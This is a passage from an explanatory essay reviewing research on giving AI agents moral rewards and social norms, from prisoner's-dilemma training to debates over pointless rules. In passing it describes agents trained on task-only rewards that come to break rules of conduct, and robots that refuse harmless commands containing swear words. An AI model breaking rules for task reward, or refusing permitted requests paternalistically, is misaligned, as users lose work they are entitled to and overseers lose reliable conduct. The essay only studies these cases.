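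*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) applied this to three repeated two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Some of the rewards depended on an action's consequences and others on whether it followed a norm. A consequence-based reward could be the sum of both players' payoffs. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, that sum is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 4 if neither does. An agent rewarded with this sum does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

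The choice of reward matters more when the group's norm is bad. The table uses games from earlier sections to compare two rewards, one based on the sum of payoffs and one for following the group's norm.

| Game | Best move for the sum of payoffs | Best move for following the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution game, return of 0.4 | Contribute | Contribute |
| Contribution game, return of 0.2 | Keep the money | Contribute |
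| A/B game in a group that plays B | Play B | Play B |

Rewarding an agent for the sum of everyone's payoffs would keep it from adopting the Melbourne students' wasteful norm, whereas rewarding it for following norms would train it to waste money as they did. Neither reward gets a group to stop playing B, because an agent that plays A against a B-player lowers the sum from 4 to 0. The agent also needs to know everyone's payoffs to calculate the sum, and it usually won't know them outside a designed game.

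An agent with this reward is also easy to exploit. It keeps cooperating with a partner who always defects, because the pair then earns 5 points in total instead of 4, even though the agent itself gets only 1. Such agents may still do some good in a mixed group. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), certain types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation.

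The method also works on language models, at least in small games. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a model with moral rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The training could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games defined by a payoff table. How far they carry over matters because models' conduct depends heavily on the game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that every model it tested cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game. Part of that difference may be because the prisoner's dilemma doesn't let players cooperate partially.

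### Several moral theories at once

A developer may not want to rely on a single moral principle. In *MoralReason* (2025), An and Du trained language models to reason according to one of three broader theories: utilitarianism, which is based on how actions affect well-being; deontology, which is based on duties and prohibitions; and virtue ethics, which is based on good character. The developer still has to choose the theory. An and Du built their training data from 680 ambiguous scenarios that people had annotated. On scenarios unlike those in training, reinforcement learning raised one model's alignment with deontology from about 0.21 to 0.66. Training also worked for utilitarianism, but virtue ethics was harder.

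Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, study how to combine theories. Each theory gives every action a value, and each has a credence, a weight that can represent the share of people who favour it. In the simplest method, an action's score is

score = Σ credence of the theory × value the theory gives the action

Szabo and Modgil argue that the credences should depend on the situation. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that dozens of people may need. Whether the insulin saves more lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict well. The robot should therefore give less weight to the utilitarian value of saving the insulin, even if most people prefer utilitarianism. Estimating the value of saving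 the patient doesn't require this forecast, so its weight can stay the same.

Adjusting the weights separately for each action has a strange consequence, as this invented example shows.

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5.0 |

Both theories prefer X, yet Y gets the higher score. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory prefers one action, the combination should too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods violates this principle. They don't regard this as necessarily a fault, but as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

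In the example, though, the reversal depends on where the utilitarian scale starts, which has no moral meaning. If the utilitarian values were 2 and 1 instead of 10 and 9, X would still be better by the same margin under utilitarianism, but X would now score 2 and Y only 1. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues more generally that moral theories usually have no common scale, so a reward that combines them depends on how the developer scales each one, and that a single combined number can hide the trade-offs.

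Ranking the norms avoids some of this. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 small worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless the agent intervenes. In one, the agent can do nothing, and five people die. It can flip a switch, and three die, or push one person onto the track, and only that person dies. The benchmark scores agents on a ranked list of norms. With two norms and the settings of the researchers' example, the higher one counts 200 times as much as the lower. Their formula gives these scores:

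| Action | Deaths | Score if "don't push" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the ranking turns the worst action into the best. When "don't push" ranks first, the two lives the switch saves change the score by only 0.002. Rosen and colleagues found that standard methods for learning under safety constraints had clear limitations on these tasks, but even a perfect score would show only that an agent had followed the ranking its designer chose. In their review, Tennant and colleagues explicitly treat the values as interchangeable and leave it to others to decide who should choose them.

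### Searching for better rules

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, searched for a good rule instead of writing one themselves. In their online game, four players depend on a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager hands out units, and each player decides how many to return and how many to keep as earnings. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, up to the pool's limit of 200. If players return five-sevenths of what they receive, the pool stays level. A player who returns nothing earns the most that round but leaves less for everyone later.

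The researchers first tested simple rules on 40 groups each. When the manager gave everyone an equal share, free-riders did no worse than the others, and only 5 per cent of groups still had a pool after 40 rounds. When shares were proportional to what players had just returned, 60 per cent of the pools survived, but every surviving group had at least one player who no longer received units. This happened because anyone who returned nothing once received nothing afterwards, and so had nothing to return. An even mixture of the two rules kept all four players receiving units in 30 per cent of groups.

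To find something better, Koster and colleagues recorded several hundred games by other participants under many mixtures of these rules. They trained neural networks to imitate the players, then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial manager to maximise these virtual players' total earnings. The manager therefore learned how people would react to its decisions, including by free-riding, rather than learning to copy what they did.

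New participants reacted much as the virtual players had. They earned about 150 per cent more in total under the trained manager than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The manager typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

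The researchers turned this last habit into a rule they could explain to players:

share = w × equal share + (1 − w) × proportional share, where w = (pool / 200)²²

With 180 units in the pool, w is only about 0.1, so the manager mostly rewards those who give back. With 190 units it is 0.32, and with a full pool everyone gets the same. In a new experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the trained manager, with less inequality. The researchers then trained a second manager on a larger collection of human games. Players earned more under it than under the simple rule, but inequality was again higher.

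Participants clearly preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. Some of that preference may be for the explanation, because the researchers told participants how the simple rule worked but said only that the trained manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to optimise norms by computer. The researchers had chosen total earnings as the goal, but participants also cared about equality and about understanding what was happening to them. In earlier work on a different game, the team had trained a manager to win players' votes instead.

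All the participants came from the UK and the US, and they couldn't talk to or punish each other, so the rule was imposed on them and was not a social norm. Applying the method to an established norm would also be harder. The virtual players could predict reactions to a new rule because they had learned from games under many rules. Recordings of a group that has only played B would not show how its members behave when others play A, so somebody would first have to persuade people to try other norms.

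### An authority that announces the norm

A group could also try another norm if somebody with authority announced it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast developed a theory in which punishment works only if people agree on what to punish. A chief, a council of elders or a court can create that agreement by classifying acts as punishable or not. Once people expect everyone else to follow the classification, nobody gains by using their own. An announcement is attractive as a correction because a member of the B group who switches to A alone loses, but ten members who switch together all gain.

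For this to work on AI agents, they must recognise which authority a group obeys. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they could in an imaginary farming community where chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. A newcomer running on GPT-4 joined a group of agents that harvested according to a fixed program and criticised anyone who picked the wrong fruit. With the added module, the newcomer asked itself before each action whether the community would criticise that action, and whether each chieftain would. It then gave more weight to chieftains whose announcements matched the community's criticism. If it halved a chieftain's weight after each mismatch, for example, a chieftain with three mismatches would keep an eighth of the original weight.

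In one test with several chieftains, all the other agents obeyed one who called for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90 per cent of the time, while the newcomer without it often failed to settle on apples. In another test, the only chieftain called for apples and the other agents ignored it. With five other agents to learn from, the newcomer with the module almost stopped picking apples, while the one without it kept picking many despite the criticism.

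The module therefore identifies whom the group obeys, not whom it should obey. The researchers told the agents that the community did better if everyone harvested the same fruit, but the game included no such benefit. If the ignored chieftain had been right about apples, the newcomer would still have learned to ignore the announcements. In one conversation from that test, the agents criticised the rush to pick apples, appealed to the elders' teaching about a diverse harvest, and then all picked bananas. An authority needs existing followers to change a bad norm, and it can just as easily announce a worse one.

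### Selection by human judgement

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, leave the norms to the people who use a system. They model a population of copies of one AI agent. In each generation, all the copies face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that took it leaves m successors, and the rest leave none. If people reward the task with probability p and a share f of the copies choose it, the population's long-run growth rate is

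log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The population grows fastest when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which simplifies to f = p. This means its copies take each action as often as people reward it. The table gives an example in which people reward the task 80 per cent of the time and each successful copy leaves two successors.

| Copies choosing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Growth per generation |
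|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct the first time people reward conduct |

A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but if every copy in a population does so, they can all lose at once because they face the same outcome. If each copy had its own user who reacted independently, always choosing the task would be best for the population too. If all copies face the same outcome in half of the generations, the population does best when 88 per cent of copies choose the task.

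Brennan and colleagues also compare ways of setting f. One is to give the task and the rule fixed weights, much like a moral term in a reward. They prove that if the agent gives the task any weight at all, a valuable enough task will make it break the rule almost every time, even where people never reward that. A policy that learns from experience avoids this. In each kind of situation, it chooses the task with probability

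(1 + times people rewarded the task) / (2 + times the situation arose)

If people have rewarded conduct in all 139 cases, the policy has a 1 in 141 (0.7 per cent) probability of breaking the rule, however valuable the task. In a simulated environment with 144 situations, it lost about a fifteenth as much growth as the best fixed weights.

Such a policy also inherits people's norms in proportion to their support. Averaging the Moral Machine votes would make a car spare the executive every time, but a population that matched people's choices would spare the executive only slightly more than half the time. A weak prejudice would stay weak and would disappear only if people stopped rewarding it altogether. If everyone rewarded wasteful contributions, as the Melbourne students tended to, the policy would learn to make them every time. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed environment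 can socialise an agent as effectively as a good one.

Later training can also weaken what people have taught an agent. If developers train the same agent in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, then by the formula it will break the rule about 10 per cent of the time after 14 more cases, and half the time after 139. A developer can prevent this by prohibiting an action outright, at the risk of making a mistaken rule permanent. These results apply to an idealised learner that counts cases. The researchers also ran experiments with small neural networks, but caution that these don't show that deployed language models work the same way.

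### Why keep a rule that does nothing?

Even if a correction worked perfectly, a developer would have to decide whether to remove pointless rules as well as harmful ones. Hadfield and her colleagues make the most developed case for keeping the pointless ones. Wynn and colleagues, who include Hadfield, call silly rules "essential to the stability of the normative system". They cite the theory of appropriateness by Leibo and colleagues and the 2018 simulation, in which silly rules that imposed little burden let members see who would enforce the important ones.

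In that theory, people decide what is appropriate largely by precedent, and a rule doesn't need a useful effect to count. If a guest ignores a dress code because clothes don't affect the dinner, the other guests still think the guest behaved badly. An AI system that followed only the norms it judged useful would make the same mistake constantly, because groups have rules about almost everything. Wynn and colleagues point out that even the freedom to choose what to read is a norm, so no system can avoid the issue by having no norms.

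There is also good reason to distrust outsiders who judge a rule pointless, since the ash in the maize and the Awá men's dark feathers looked pointless too. A developer who removes rules that seem pointless from a system used by millions is making that judgement for groups they have never met.

The argument from order is weaker than the argument from ignorance. Silly rules helped the simulated groups only when signaling took little effort, and only through enforcement, so a machine that only follows the dress code would contribute little. To get the full benefit, people would have to accept machines that reprimand them for breaking it.

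### Why let rules go?

That prospect is one of the concerns Coggins and Steinert (2023) raise in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*. They object to the assumption, which they find throughout robotics, that a robot behaves well if it follows people's norms. Many people in English-speaking countries shake hands because others expect it, even though it spreads germs and some of them dislike being touched. Other norms have caused enormous harm. Most white Americans once supported racial segregation, and a robot that took its norms from a fair vote among them would have upheld it.

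Machines may also make bad norms harder to change. Coggins and Steinert describe students who disliked heavy drinking but took part because they believed their classmates approved. Bicchieri found that many parents who hit their children opposed the practice but feared that neighbours would think them weak or uncaring if they stopped. A robot that learned from watching either group, or from asking its members in public, would learn a norm that many of them rejected. By following that norm, the robot would give everyone another reason to think it was popular.

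Training text includes norms that have died out. Coggins and Steinert note that children's stories from even ten years ago may contain ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. Even the *Goofus & Gallant* strips that Frazier and colleagues kept went back to 1995.

Wynn and colleagues, on Hadfield's side of the debate, criticise current training methods for aligning models with a fixed target, when real norms vary between groups and can change quickly. They want agents that work out the rules from the sanctions a group is using now. Such an agent would stop shaking hands soon after people began to object. On this view, the way to deal with outdated norms is to make machines better at reading norms, rather than to make them follow fewer.

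An agent that learns norms by watching what people sanction can't easily tell a reform from an offence. When Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg appeared at work in casual clothes, an observer could have thought they didn't know how to dress. It became clear only later that office dress codes were disappearing. A robot that updates its norms too slowly helps preserve the old one, as Coggins and Steinert explain, and one that updates too fast abandons rules that people want to keep.

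Under the counting policy of Brennan and colleagues, an agent that has seen people welcome a handshake 139 times needs about as many refusals before it offers its hand only half the time. A shorter memory would let it adapt sooner, but would also let a few weeks of careless training undo good norms. The agent can't use a long memory for good norms and a short one for bad norms unless someone tells it which are which.

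Sanctions are also the wrong evidence when people enforce a norm they privately reject. In the simulation by Centola and colleagues, nearly everyone enforced a norm that nearly everyone opposed. An AI agent that read those sanctions perfectly would enforce the norm too. Coggins and Steinert have the stronger argument here, because more skill at reading norms would only make the agent enforce this one more reliably.

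Their own position doesn't support using machines to reform people, however. They call it paternalism when a robot makes its users follow norms that someone else has chosen for them, such as a robot that won't respond to commands containing swear words. A robot that refused to go along with a harmless custom to wean people off it would be open to the same criticism. They also worry that machines will weaken norms worth keeping. Voice assistants respond best to blunt commands, and several researchers have reported that regular users begin to speak that way to people. A machine that needs only the command might well classify "please" as pointless.

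The two sides therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Hadfield's strongest cases are rules that take little effort to follow and have no direct effect, while Coggins and Steinert's are rules that hurt people. They differ over what a system should do when it can't tell which kind of rule it faces, which is most of the time. This choice is more serious for a model that talks to millions of people, because it might affect a convention that a single dissenter would hardly change. The model may entrench a custom by following it, or end it by ignoring it before anyone has decided to.

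### Who decides

Coggins and Steinert go through the usual ways of choosing a robot's norms and find a problem with each.

| Source of the norms | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Experts or the manufacturer | They impose their own idea of what is good for others, and overlook other groups' customs |
| A majority of users | The minority has to live with norms it rejects |
| Users' behaviour or stated views | People may hide what they think, or follow habits they would like to drop |
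| Written text | Some of the norms are out of date |

They suggest correcting robots that follow norms rather than giving up on them. Researchers could retrain the robots on newer material, involve marginalised groups in the design, and use focus groups to ask whether people endorse a norm or follow it only because they think others expect it. Anonymous questions, like the anonymous grades at the wine tasting, would be a better test than focus groups, where people answer in front of others.

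People can also judge a rule better once they have lived under another. Koster and colleagues' participants rated the managers after playing under them, and their answers showed that they cared about fairness, which the goal of maximum earnings had left out. A workplace could do the same by trying two dress codes for a month each and then holding an anonymous vote. The people who have to follow the rule would then make the decision, but whoever picks the alternatives keeps a good deal of power, and a majority can still outvote the people a rule hurts most.

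A system can also do more than obey or break a norm. It could follow a harmless dress code, decline to criticise anyone who doesn't, and tell people who ask that most of their colleagues said in confidence that they would rather drop it. It would then provide little of the enforcement that Hadfield's models depend on, but its compliance would no longer falsely suggest that everyone approves. The same honesty could do damage in the case of the ash rule, so somebody would have to find out what that rule does before telling the cooks that most of them think it a waste of time.
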